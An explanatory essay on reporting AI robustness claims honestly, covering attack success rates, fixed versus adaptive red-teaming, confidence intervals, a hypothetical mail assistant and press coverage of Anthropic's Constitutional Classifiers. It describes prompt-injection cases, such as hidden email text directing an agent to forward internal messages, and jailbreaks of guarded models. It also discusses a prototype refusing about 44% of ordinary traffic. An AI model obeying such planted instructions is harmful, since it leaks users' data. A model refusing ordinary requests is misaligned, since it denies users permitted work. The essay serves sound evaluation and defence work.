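# Stating an AI robustness claim honestly to engineers, auditors, regulators and users

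## What a robustness claim says and who reads it

A robustness claim is a statement of how well an AI system keeps to its intended behaviour under attack or unusual input. Developers make these claims in technical documents, sales material and dealings with governments, and testers increasingly report the underlying results as percentages. The same result then reaches people who differ widely in their knowledge of testing and have different decisions to make.

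*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness as a system's ability to continue behaving acceptably, as specified beforehand, when its inputs or operating conditions change. Under this definition, a robustness claim identifies the system, the behaviour it will maintain, the conditions, and the criterion for passing. The paper's example is an image classifier that must maintain a minimum accuracy on pictures with a stated amount of noise. Passing that test does not show how well the classifier handles fog or blur, because evidence about one kind of change does not establish robustness to another. If the change is a deliberate attack, a tester also needs a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about what the attacker can know and do.

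Attack success rates for AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf, e.g. by sending messages or running programs) can differ greatly between conditions. VentureBeat's 2026 report on attacks against Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 could accurately have used either 0% or 57.1% as its headline figure. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. With safeguards, the chance that at least one attempt had succeeded by the 200th was 57.1%.

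### Safeguards and the attacks on them

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a system from doing something forbidden. For instance, a bank's chatbot might pass every draft answer through a filter that blocks account numbers. The International AI Safety Report (2025), written to inform policymakers, describes developers combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that any one failure does less damage.

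This layering complicates a claim, because testers may have attacked the bare model or the model with some or all of its safeguards running. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products that share one model and differ in their safeguards. (A system card is a document in which a developer describes the intended uses, tests and limits of a model and its safeguards.) In 23% of the runs in one security test of Fable 5.1, a safeguard passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered instead. Attacks succeeded at about the same low rate whether or not this happened, so the switch did not distort the score. Still, anyone who read the score as a measurement of a single model would have been wrong.

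A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do what its safeguards forbid, such as drafting a scam letter it has just refused to write. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology report of the US standards institute NIST, classifies the attacker as the system's own user. Jailbreaks vary greatly in severity. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, though developers define that range differently, while a narrow one may allow only a single kind of minor misbehaviour. When Anthropic proposed its own severity scale in 2026, it observed that developers and governments had no agreed framework for describing how bad a jailbreak is.

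In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party who hides instructions in material the system reads, and the system obeys them against its user's interest. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden text that tells an agent to forward the last month of internal messages. The user asks only for a summary of the inbox, but the agent forwards the messages. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from instructions that the user types in. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI systems, calls it agent hijacking. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda has found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

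The weakness arises because current agents take in the developer's instructions and outside data as one input, with no firm boundary between them. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, considers prevention impossible in the general case but thinks developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. The impossibility claim is open to dispute, since a different architecture might keep instructions and data apart, but there is good support for the claim that blocking has improved. On a benchmark of prompt injections, Anthropic's September 2026 card reports that attackers' success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% on one attempt and 1.0% within 15. For most models from other developers, the rate within 15 attempts was between 24% and 53%. A developer in late 2026 may therefore have real progress to report, and a claim that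 buried it under warnings would also misinform readers.

### How testers arrive at a percentage

Red-teaming means paying or inviting people to attack a system to find its weaknesses. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They found at least one successful attack against every model, but the number of successful attacks varied sharply between models.

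Testers can also run a fixed test, which uses a set of attacks written in advance. In an adaptive test, the attackers see how the system responds and change their attacks to suit. Results from the two can differ widely, as an experiment in CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, shows. CAISI tested an agent running on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of the existing attacks it tried, the strongest succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers then developed new attacks for that model using one portion of the tasks. When they tried these attacks on tasks they had held back, the success rate rose to 81%.

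That model and its figures are long out of date, but the mechanism behind the figures still applies. Anthropic's 2026 card notes that models which competitors attacked directly tend to do worse on the resulting collection of attacks than models they didn't attack, because people tailor an attack to its target. The card therefore leaves the directly attacked models out of its comparison. This makes the comparison fairer, but the published rates then describe models facing attacks that people developed against other models.

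Testers usually summarise either kind of test with the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked scenarios, in which the forbidden behaviour occurred. If testers plant instructions in 200 emails and the system obeys 10 of them, the rate is 5%. The two shares are not interchangeable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that, despite the name, many published rates measure the share of the attacker's goals achieved rather than the share of attacks that succeeded, and that a tester can raise such a rate by allowing more tries at each goal.

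Someone also has to decide what counts as success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that repeating unchanged requests had an apparent success rate of 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases, and 50% when an AI model graded the answers.

Even a named benchmark can change. In July 2026 Schneier quoted a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's September card, which used an updated edition of the same benchmark, gives 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts. The updated test included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and it counted runs in which a safeguard handed the request to another model. Someone who saw the two figures without their dates might conclude that Opus 5 had become weaker, though neither test was designed to find that out.

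A system can also achieve a low attack success rate by refusing every request. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) observes that such a system is safe but useless. A claim about resistance to attack therefore means little unless the system still did its ordinary work during the test.

### The mail assistant

A hypothetical mail assistant can read a customer's email and send replies. Anthropic singles out this combination of access to private data and the power to act for the user as exposed to prompt injection.

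The assistant's developer has run two tests. In a fixed test of 1,000 emails with planted instructions, the assistant obeyed the instructions in 12. In an adaptive test, red-teamers had up to 20 tries at each of 100 scenarios. Each scenario pairs an ordinary task, such as answering a supplier, with a harmful action the attacker wants the assistant to take instead. The red-teamers succeeded in 30 scenarios.

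The marketing department proposes the line "blocks 98.8% of attacks".

The line is literally true as a description of the fixed test. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish descriptive statements, which summarise what happened in a particular test, from inferential ones, which extend the result to other cases, and evaluative ones, such as that one system is safer than another. "The assistant disregarded 988 of these 1,000 planted instructions" is descriptive. Marketing made it inferential by removing the test, putting the verb in the present tense and using a noun that covers any attack by anyone. Most readers will then draw the evaluative conclusion that the product is secure. The fixed test alone doesn't support either the inferential claim or the evaluative one, and the adaptive result is evidence against both.

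The 1.2% and the 30% measure different things, and neither is the true failure rate. The assistant failed on 1.2% of emails, each sent once, which shows roughly how it fares against a batch of known attacks. It failed in 30% of scenarios when someone could try up to 20 times and learn along the way, which shows roughly how it fares against a person who keeps trying. Each figure has its own margin of error, and their average would be meaningless. Which one matters more depends on who is asking.

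### Four readers and what each has to decide

An engineer at another company who wants to put the mail assistant into an office product has to decide whether to build on it and what to add. She might let it send replies unattended, and keep a log in case something goes wrong, if she relied on the 98.8% figure. Knowing the adaptive result, she would more likely make the customer approve outgoing messages, at least those to new addresses, even though this makes the product less convenient.

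She would also want to know which 30 scenarios failed, because she couldn't decide where to put the extra protection from a single percentage. When CAISI measured five hijacking tasks, the average success rate was 57%, but some tasks had much higher rates than others, and the harm ranged from sending an innocuous email to a stranger to stealing a user's files.

The auditor decides whether the evidence supports the claim. Owotogbe and colleagues describe a robustness audit as an assessment of the available evidence against a stated claim, within a defined scope and against stated criteria. Marketing's line gives an auditor hardly anything to assess, since it doesn't specify the version of the assistant, the kind of attack or the threshold for passing. Of the four readers, the auditor is the least likely to be misled, because an auditor's job includes asking for the records behind a number.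 However, that protection depends on access to the developer's internal results. An auditor who can see them will find the adaptive test, but one who can only query the system and observe its output may never learn that the test took place.

A regulator decides whether to permit, restrict or investigate a system. Such decisions can depend on a single weakness. In the summer of 2026, the US government placed export controls on two Anthropic models over a jailbreak and then lifted them, as Quartz (2026) reported. The EU's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to reach an appropriate level of robustness, but someone still has to judge what level is appropriate. Providers who breach their obligations under the Act face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

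To an official with many products to review, 98.8% looks like a better score than a competitor's 90%, even though the competitor may have earned its 90% against adaptive attackers. A regulator also has to consider every mailbox at once. Anthropic points out in its card that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent the attack works on. A weakness that seems tolerable for one customer may therefore not be tolerable across a country. The slogan could persuade the official to take no action on the mail assistant, when learning about the 30 broken scenarios would have led them to at least write to the developer.

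The user decides which email accounts the assistant can access, perhaps the one that receives newsletters, or perhaps the one with medical letters and password resets. He has no test records and could do little with them. He will probably take 98.8% as his own odds of avoiding trouble. He will worry too much if he thinks that 1.2% of all his email will cause trouble, since the figure covers only emails with planted instructions, and he may receive very few of those. He may also worry too little, by assuming that the assistant will resist someone targeting him 98.8% of the time, when that person can watch what the assistant does and try again, much as the red-teamers did.

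So the line would mislead the engineer, the regulator and the user, each about a different thing, without containing a false number. Printing the full test report instead would serve the auditor and perhaps the engineer, but the user would not read past the first page. The developer has to write several versions of one claim, and the difficulty is deciding what may change between them. Vocabulary, length and the amount of technical detail may change. The 30 broken scenarios are a harder case. Perhaps the user's version can omit the figure if it explains that a persistent attacker sometimes succeeds, but it is much less clear that it can omit the persistent attacker. A rule against false statements does not settle the matter, since it would allow "blocks 98.8% of attacks", which is true of the fixed test.

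## Working out what the tests support

The developer has to decide what the claim is before anyone writes four versions of it, because someone who already has a slogan in mind will be tempted to pick whichever test supports it. Most of the work is record-keeping, and the arithmetic fits on a page.

### What to record

NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document for evaluators from an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover red-teaming or safeguard tests. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a blog post from Canada's industry department for the same network, is more relevant. It recommends that evaluators state a test's purpose and method, the exact system and settings, the limits of the result, and any ties to the developer. Applied to attack tests, this advice leads to a record like the one below. The example is invented, including the mail assistant's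 version number, filter and refusal figures.

| What to record | Fixed test | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|
| System version and safeguards | Version 2.3, outgoing-mail filter on | The same |
| Attacker's knowledge | Public attacks, none of them written for this assistant | Red-teamers saw every reply and action, but not the filter's design |
| Attacker's budget | One try per email | Up to 20 tries per scenario |
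| What counted as success | The assistant carried out the planted instruction | The assistant took the scenario's harmful action |
| Who judged | An automatic check of the test mailbox's log; an employee confirmed every success and read a sample of the failures | The same |
| Number of trials | 1,000 emails | 100 scenarios |
| Result | 12 successes | 30 successes |
| Date | October 2026 | October 2026 |
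| Who ran it | The developer's staff | Outside red-teamers whom the developer paid |
| Cost in harmless requests | 8 of 400 refused | The same measurement |

The assistant's version number may not identify the model that was tested. Rando and colleagues point out that companies often update closed models without announcing it, so version 2.3 of the assistant might run on a different model in November than in October. If the assistant relies on another company's model, the developer should also record that model's identifier.

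Testers often borrow a definition of success without examining it. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. They then ran eight automated judges on the same answers from two older models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. One judge made Llama 2 look weaker and another made Llama 3 look weaker, while a human annotator found little difference between the models.

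The mail assistant's developer has an easier task, because they can check a log to see whether a message left the mailbox. They still have to make some decisions before the test, such as whether to count a harmful email as a failure if the assistant drafts it but the filter stops it. Here it doesn't count, because the claim is about the assistant with its filter on, but an engineer who plans to remove the filter would want a count that includes those drafts.

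A judge's mistakes matter most when the true rate is low. Chouldechova and colleagues give a relation that can be written as m = c × t + f × (1 − t), where m is the rate the tester measures, t is the true rate, c is the share of real successes the judge catches, and f is the share of failed attacks it wrongly counts as successes. If the mail assistant's checker caught every real success but also raised a false alarm on 1% of the failed attacks, a measured rate of 1.2% would correspond to a true rate of only 0.2%. If it raised no false alarms but caught only 60% of the real successes, the true rate would be 2%. An employee therefore has to read some of the 988 apparent failures as well as the 12 successes. The judge should also be separate from the defence because, as Rando and colleagues note, a defence that rejected whatever the tester's own judge called unsafe would by definition get a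 perfect score.

The adaptive test has 100 trials, one per scenario, but it is easy to count each try as a trial by mistake. If the red-teamers stopped at their first success in each scenario, they made between 1,430 and 2,000 tries, and their 30 successes are about 2% of that total. Someone could report this as the adaptive test's attack success rate. It is correct as a rate per try, but reporting it alone would leave out that a persistent attacker got through in 30 of the 100 scenarios.

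A low attack success rate means little without the false-alarm rate, which is how often the model wrongly flags harmless requests. That rate varies widely between models. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to spot prompt injections in web pages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of the harmless pages. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged 4% to 5% but missed more attacks. The false-alarm rate also depends on how the tester counts refusals. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify 25% to 30% of the pages. Its false-alarm rate was 7% to 9% on the pages it classified, and 20% to 24% when every refusal was counted as an alarm.

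### How far chance could have moved the result

If the developer had tested a different 1,000 emails of the same kind, the assistant might have obeyed 9 of them, or 16. A confidence interval is the range of true rates compatible with a test result, given the number of trials. ISED proposes that almost all evaluations should report one. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%.

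The Wilson interval is a standard choice for pass-or-fail results. If the true success rate were r, the share of successes in n trials would fall within about 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n) of r roughly 95% of the time. The interval contains every r for which the observed share falls within that range. At a true rate of 3%, the developer would expect 30 successes in 1,000 emails, give or take 11, so a result of 12 excludes 3% from the interval. The interval does include 2%, since 12 is within the expected 20, give or take 9.

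For the fixed test, 12 of 1,000 is 1.2%, with a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 2.1%. For the adaptive test, 30 of 100 is 30%, with an interval of about 22% to 40%. The developer's 8 refusals in 400 harmless requests come to 2%, with an interval of about 1% to 4%.

Many textbooks teach a simpler method, which calculates the band only once, at the observed rate. It is unreliable when that rate is near zero. With no successes, the band has no width, and the method gives a true rate of exactly 0% however few trials there were. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) simulated small tests of language models, found that these textbook intervals contained the true value far less often than they should, and recommended Wilson or Bayesian intervals. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also found that Wilson was one of the two best methods for pass-or-fail data.

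An interval accounts only for random sampling error. If the 1,000 emails were variations on 20 templates, the developer would have something closer to 20 trials than to 1,000, but the calculation above would still give the same narrow range. The interval also doesn't account for kinds of attack the test left out, or for doubt about whether the tests are the right evidence for the claim.

### When nothing got through

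Developers like to report zero successes, which readers can easily mistake for a true rate of zero. Under the "rule of three", if n independent trials produce no successes, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n.

If attacks succeed at a true rate r, the chance that all n attacks fail is (1 − r)^n. The highest rate compatible with zero successes is the one at which that result would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − r)^n = 0.05 gives r ≈ 3/n, so 0 successes in 300 attacks still allows a rate of about 1%. A developer who wants to claim a rate below one in a thousand needs about 3,000 attacks without a success.

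The 0% result that VentureBeat reported for Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment came from 200 attempts. If those attempts were independent, the rule of three allows a true rate of up to 1.5%. Smaller tests allow much higher rates. In one scenario of the benchmark in *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), the same model withstood all 60 attacks, and the paper gives an upper limit of 6.0%. It uses the Wilson method, which sets the limit a little higher than the rule of three does. *Adaptive Adversaries* adds that zero successes in a small sample should not be read as a guarantee of robustness.

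### Repeated attempts

The 1.2% applies to one hostile email, and a customer may receive many. If each email has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that k emails all fail is (1 − p)^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At 1.2%, fifty hostile emails give about a 45% chance that the assistant obeys at least one. The low and high ends of the interval around 1.2% give chances of about 30% and about 65%.

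The formula holds only if the attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success. This is roughly true of fifty emails from unconnected senders who use the same mix of attacks as the test, but not of fifty copies of one email, because an attack that fails once will often keep failing.

More generally, the formula gives too high a figure when an attacker repeats attempts at targets that differ in difficulty. Suppose that one scenario never breaks and another breaks on 20% of tries, for an average of 10%. Over ten tries the formula gives 65%, but the true average is 45% because repetition never breaks the first scenario. Published figures show the same pattern. Single attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when it operated a computer without safeguards. The formula would make success by the 200th attempt practically certain, but VentureBeat gives 78.6%. Schneier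 quotes single-attempt rates of 0.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. For success within 15 attempts, the formula gives about 3.0% and 7.2%, but the measured rates were 2.0% and 5.5%.

The formula gives too low a figure when the attacker learns from each failure. Jain and colleagues built their benchmark to measure this. In each of its 21 scenarios, one AI model tries to make another break a rule, for instance by approving a package that isn't on the permitted list. The attacking model sees every reply and can revise its approach for up to 15 rounds, while the defending model starts afresh each time. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 contests altogether.

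Judged on the first round alone, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% of the time against Gemini. By the 15th round the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%. Across all three models, the share of contests that the attacker had won rose as follows:

| Rounds allowed | Contests won by the attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.7% |
| 5 | 5.1% |
| 10 | 9.0% |
| 15 | 11.4% |

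If each round had been an independent try with the first round's success rate, the attacker would have won only about 4.7% of contests by round 15. Its cumulative win rate was still rising when the contests ended, so the 11.4% figure depends on the computing budget, and there is no reason to treat it as a ceiling.

A smaller experiment by the same researchers makes learning the likely explanation. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers who had the same 15 tries but no memory of them won none. The record therefore needs separate rows for the attacker's knowledge and the number of tries.

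The benchmark's defending models had no working tools, so a success means that a model wrote something forbidden, and no attack moved any money or mail. The number of successes also depends on the scoring rule. Counting forbidden text anywhere in the output, including inside refusals, raised the attackers' wins from 108 to 152.

A comparison between two attack success rates can be worthless if it ignores how many tries each attack got. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported 89% success for its own attack method and 31% for a rival. The study used 392 responses to each request for its own method but only one for the rival. If each response independently had a 1% chance of success, 392 responses would give a 98% chance of at least one success.

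### Why fixed tests flatter a defence

A fixed test usually makes a defence look stronger than it is, even when the tester is honest, because nobody tailored the attacks to the system being tested. Jain and colleagues measured this effect by replaying sequences of attacks that had already worked. The sequences succeeded in 67% of replays against the model they had first worked against, and in 12% against the other models. Developers can also train a system on well-known attacks, or tune a filter until it catches them, and then do well on a test that uses the same attacks.

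The best-known evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025; USENIX Security 2026), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. It tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against one defence, success rose from 2% on a fixed benchmark to 96%. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated attacker succeeded 69% of the time, while human red-teamers collectively succeeded in every scenario. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported the same pattern on a smaller scale, with success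 rates above 50% against all eight defences tested.

Nasr and colleagues gave these attackers considerable resources, and in some cases full knowledge of the defence, which is more than most people attacking a mailbox will ever have. The attackers' 90% success rate therefore doesn't predict what will happen to an ordinary customer. But the paper does undermine the inference from "few known attacks succeed" to "attacks rarely succeed", which marketing made when it based its slogan on the mail assistant's fixed test.

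A fixed test is still worth running because it can approximate what a browser agent meets on the web today. Chen and colleagues collected prompt injections, most of them from live websites where a browser agent had encountered them between September 2025 and September 2026. The team replayed the injections unchanged against seven agents, and they succeeded on 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks. When an automated attacker could revise each injection up to 64 times, the rates rose to between 31% and 95%.

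Their results also show that a fixed test can rank two systems in the wrong order. Unchanged injections succeeded on 0.5% of tasks against GPT-5.5 and 2.1% against Claude Sonnet 5, so GPT-5.5 looked safer. After the injections were revised, the figures were 65% and 31%. For 64 tries, the formula for repeated attempts gives about 27% for GPT-5.5, which is far too low, and about 73% for Sonnet 5, which is far too high. A developer who needs to know how a system does against a persistent attacker has to test that directly, because it can't be dependably calculated from single attempts.

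Attackers succeeded against the mail assistant 25 times as often in the adaptive test (30%) as in the fixed test (1.2%), but adaptation may not explain the whole difference. The red-teamers had up to 20 tries, while the fixed test allowed one. Twenty independent tries at 1.2% would break about 21% of scenarios, just below the bottom of the adaptive test's interval. Much of the gap might therefore come from the extra tries alone. To find out, the developer would have to give some attackers the same 20 tries without letting them see the results, as Jain and colleagues did. Until then, the developer can report both figures but can't attribute the difference to the attackers' skill.

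### The claim in full

The developer can now write the sentence from which every later version will come. It should contain only what the tests measured. The 45% for fifty emails stays out, because it depends on an assumption about how attacks arrive, though a version for a particular reader may add it along with that assumption. Words such as "secure" and "rarely" stay out as well, since choosing words for a probability is a separate task. The result is too long for almost any reader:

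> Version 2.3 of the mail assistant was tested in October 2026 with its outgoing-mail filter on. In one test, the developer's staff took 1,000 emails from public attacks and sent each one once. The assistant carried out the planted instruction in 12 of them (1.2%, 95% interval 0.7% to 2.1%). In the other, outside red-teamers paid by the developer had up to 20 tries at each of 100 scenarios. They could see the assistant's replies and actions but not the filter's design. The assistant took the harmful action in 30 scenarios (30%, 95% interval 22% to 40%). In both tests, an automatic check of the mailbox log determined whether an attack had succeeded, and an employee confirmed the successes and read a sample of the failures. With the same settings, the assistant refused 8 of 400 harmless requests (2%, 95% interval 1% to 4%).

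## How confidence grows as a claim is retold

The full claim about the mail assistant is well over a hundred words long, and almost nobody who passes it on will repeat them all. A salesperson will want one line, a journalist will want a headline, and a buyer will remember a number. A shorter claim can still be fair, but people tend to cut the words that limit a claim because they are the dullest part.

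### Six common changes

The same few changes recur as a claim is retold. The examples below use the mail assistant's figures, but versions 2.2 and 2.4 are invented for illustration.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A qualifier disappears | With its outgoing-mail filter on, the assistant obeyed 12 of 1,000 planted instructions. | The assistant obeyed 12 of 1,000 planted instructions. |
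| "None found" becomes "none exists" | In 70 scenarios, the red-teamers found no attack that worked within 20 tries. | In 70 scenarios, no attack works. |
| A result moves to another version | Version 2.3 obeyed 1.2% of the planted instructions. | Version 2.4 obeys 1.2% of planted instructions. |
| A comparison becomes an absolute | Version 2.3 obeyed fewer planted instructions than version 2.2. | Version 2.3 resists planted instructions. |
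| The unit or denominator changes | The red-teamers broke 30 of 100 scenarios, with up to 20 tries at each. | About 2% of the red-teamers' attempts succeeded. |
| A test result becomes a prediction | The assistant disregarded 988 of 1,000 planted instructions. | The assistant will protect you from 98.8% of attacks. |

The "after" sentences about 12 of 1,000 instructions and 2% of attempts are still true, so someone who checked them against the test records would find nothing wrong.

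The strength of "none found" as evidence depends on how good the search was. The rule of three limits the true rate when the trials are a random sample, but red-teamers don't sample attacks at random. One person with a better idea may break every scenario that the others gave up on.

The changes also accumulate. An engineer reports that 30 out of 100 scenarios were broken, her manager remembers that about 2% of attempts got through, and a salesperson writes "stops 98% of attacks". The assistant did much worse on the adaptive test than on the fixed test, but the slogans based on the two results are now nearly the same.

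### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

Anthropic published a defence against jailbreaks in early 2025 with unusually detailed results, so readers can trace its claims from the research paper to later accounts. The defence consists of classifiers, separate models that read the user's request and the main model's answer and block either if it looks forbidden. Their training examples come from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which Anthropic calls a constitution.

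Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested two versions in two different ways:

| | Prototype | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Attackers | 183 active participants, for an estimated 3,000 hours or more | Automatically generated prompts |
| Result | No single jailbreak got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions | Attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them |
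| Refusals | About 44% of ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without the classifiers |

People therefore spent thousands of hours attacking a system that refused too much to be usable. The low refusal figure comes from a different system, which those people never attacked, so neither test showed that a single system was both robust and usable.

Some of the paper's figures are cautious. Its "over 3,000" hours of red-teaming is the bottom of a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, with a central estimate of 4,720. Other figures depend heavily on the choice of attacks, and neither 86% nor 14% is the general rate at which jailbreaks succeed against Claude without classifiers. The 86% comes from prompts that the researchers had selected because they worked on a model without safety training. The 14% is the approximate success rate of a sample of the red-teamers' own prompts, which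 fell to 0.5% with the prototype's classifiers. The red-teamers had often reworded their questions so much to get past the classifiers that the answers were no longer very harmful.

The meaning of "universal" also changed. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on the vast majority of queries in a domain, but in this test a jailbreak had to work on all ten questions to count as universal. Red-teamers submitted 113 reports. In nine of them, the model answered more than six questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. In none did it answer more than five with as much detail as the unguarded model.

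*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post about the paper, is mostly careful. It keeps the two versions apart, admits that the prototype refused too many harmless questions, and warns that new techniques may defeat the system. But it omits the nine partial successes and drops a qualifier. The opening paragraph says the updated version achieved similar robustness "on synthetic evaluations", while a later passage says only that it achieves "a similar level of robustness". The post also gives the number of generated prompts as 10,000, while the paper describes the attacks behind the 86% figure as a held-out set of 5,681.

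### What the press did with it

Some journalists distinguished between the versions. BGR's *Anthropic Dares You To Try To Jailbreak Claude AI* and The Decoder (2025) both explained that the first version refused too many innocent requests and that the 95% figure came from a test of a later version.

Others merged the results. A February 2025 VentureBeat article described the prototype, credited it with the fall from 86% to 4.4%, and then presented the red-teaming as a further test of the same system. The article left out the prototype's refusal problem, which gave readers the impression that one system had survived 3,000 hours of attack and hardly ever refused a harmless question, though nobody had tested such a system. MSPoweruser's *You won't easily jailbreak Anthropic's Claude AI models anymore* merged the results in the same way, and its headline extended them to Claude models in general.

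SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* (2025), a reprint from MIT Technology Review, is a milder case. It says Anthropic ran a second test on "the shield", as though there were only one, but it later mentions newer versions with fewer false alarms and quotes a red-teamer who found that the system often refused basic questions about biology and chemistry. It also reports that nobody got Claude to answer more than five of the ten questions. That is true of single reports judged by the stricter standard, which the article doesn't mention.

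Some errors made Anthropic's results look worse. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system it says can stop almost all AI jailbreaks* reported an "81.6% reduction" in successful jailbreaks, but the rate fell by 81.6 percentage points, from 86% to 4.4%, which is a reduction of about 95%. The article also quoted the updated version's 0.38% and then the prototype's "impractically high refusal rates" as if they described the same system.

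The largest increase in confidence came in Shapiro (2025), *Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers Block AI Jailbreaks with 95% Success*, a newsletter article written with ChatGPT's help. Anthropic had written that, to its knowledge, no fully robust deep-learning model was in production. Shapiro wrote that no model had been immune to jailbreaks "until now", implying that one now existed. Most of the rest of her article is accurate, including its separation of the two tests and its list of limitations.

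### The trouble with counting only universal jailbreaks

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) raised a different objection in *Constitutional Classifiers* on the day of the announcement. He was disappointed that Anthropic had asked only for a single universal jailbreak, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have shown a worrying gap in the protection.

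Sharma and colleagues made this choice because someone without training who wants to make a weapon needs reliable, detailed answers about many steps and can't tell when an answer is wrong. To illustrate this, they modelled a 50-step process in which the attacker does as well at each step as their best red-teamer did. In this model, the classifiers cut the chance of completing all 50 steps by a factor of about 100,000.

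The paper offers the model as an illustration, not an estimate. The model treats the steps as independent and doesn't let the attacker retry a failed step, as a real attacker could. An attacker with some training might need help with only one step, and then a narrow jailbreak for that step would be enough. The number of universal jailbreaks is a sensible measure of how well the system protects against a novice, but it doesn't show how often the system reveals something dangerous. The paper includes figures that help show this, such as the number of successful reports per question, which ranged from four for the hardest to over 30 for the easiest. Willison's complaint is strongest against the post, which omits those figures.

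From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. On 9 February Jan Leike, an Anthropic researcher, announced that someone had got through all eight, but that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. Four days later the company reported that four participants had got through all eight. One had used a universal jailbreak, and another had used one that the company considered borderline.

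The Decoder exaggerated in the other direction when it reported the first success. It wrote that someone had bypassed "all the security mechanisms" protecting Anthropic's model, but the participant had only answered eight questions in a demo.

Anthropic reported the outcome candidly. It named the winners, described what had worked, and paid $55,000 in prizes. It also said the demo was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough, and because the company didn't repair weaknesses while the demo was running. It compared the four successes with the 339 people who had passed at least one question, a rate of about 1.2%, which is less flattering than the 0.03% for all 13,960 users. The post includes both totals. But Anthropic added the news at the bottom of the original announcement and left the top unchanged. Someone who reads only the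 opening paragraph still learns that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attack, but not about the jailbreak that got through in the demo.

### What "0.005 per 1,000 queries" counts

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the next generation. A detector that uses little compute monitors the main model's internal activity during every conversation and passes suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a stronger classifier that reads the question and answer together. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one "high-risk vulnerability", or about 0.005 per thousand attempts.

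A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The figure's numerator is the number of such attacks, and its denominator is every query the red-teamers sent, including failed experiments. An attack that meets the threshold counts once, even if its inventor could use it successfully a thousand times. The figure measures how rarely people discovered a serious method, which is useful, but it isn't the chance that an attack succeeds.

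In *Are constitutional classifiers a reliable safety layer for enterprise Claude deployments?* (2026), the security company NeuralTrust includes a table row for "jailbreak success rate". It lists 86% for the unguarded model, 4.4% for the 2025 classifiers and 0.005 per 1,000 queries for the new ones. Anyone who converts the last entry to a percentage gets 0.0005% and will conclude that the new system is almost 9,000 times as strong as the old one. Elsewhere, the page gives the figure as "99.995% of tested attacks" blocked. That is wrong even if the figure is mistakenly read as a success rate, which would give 99.9995%.

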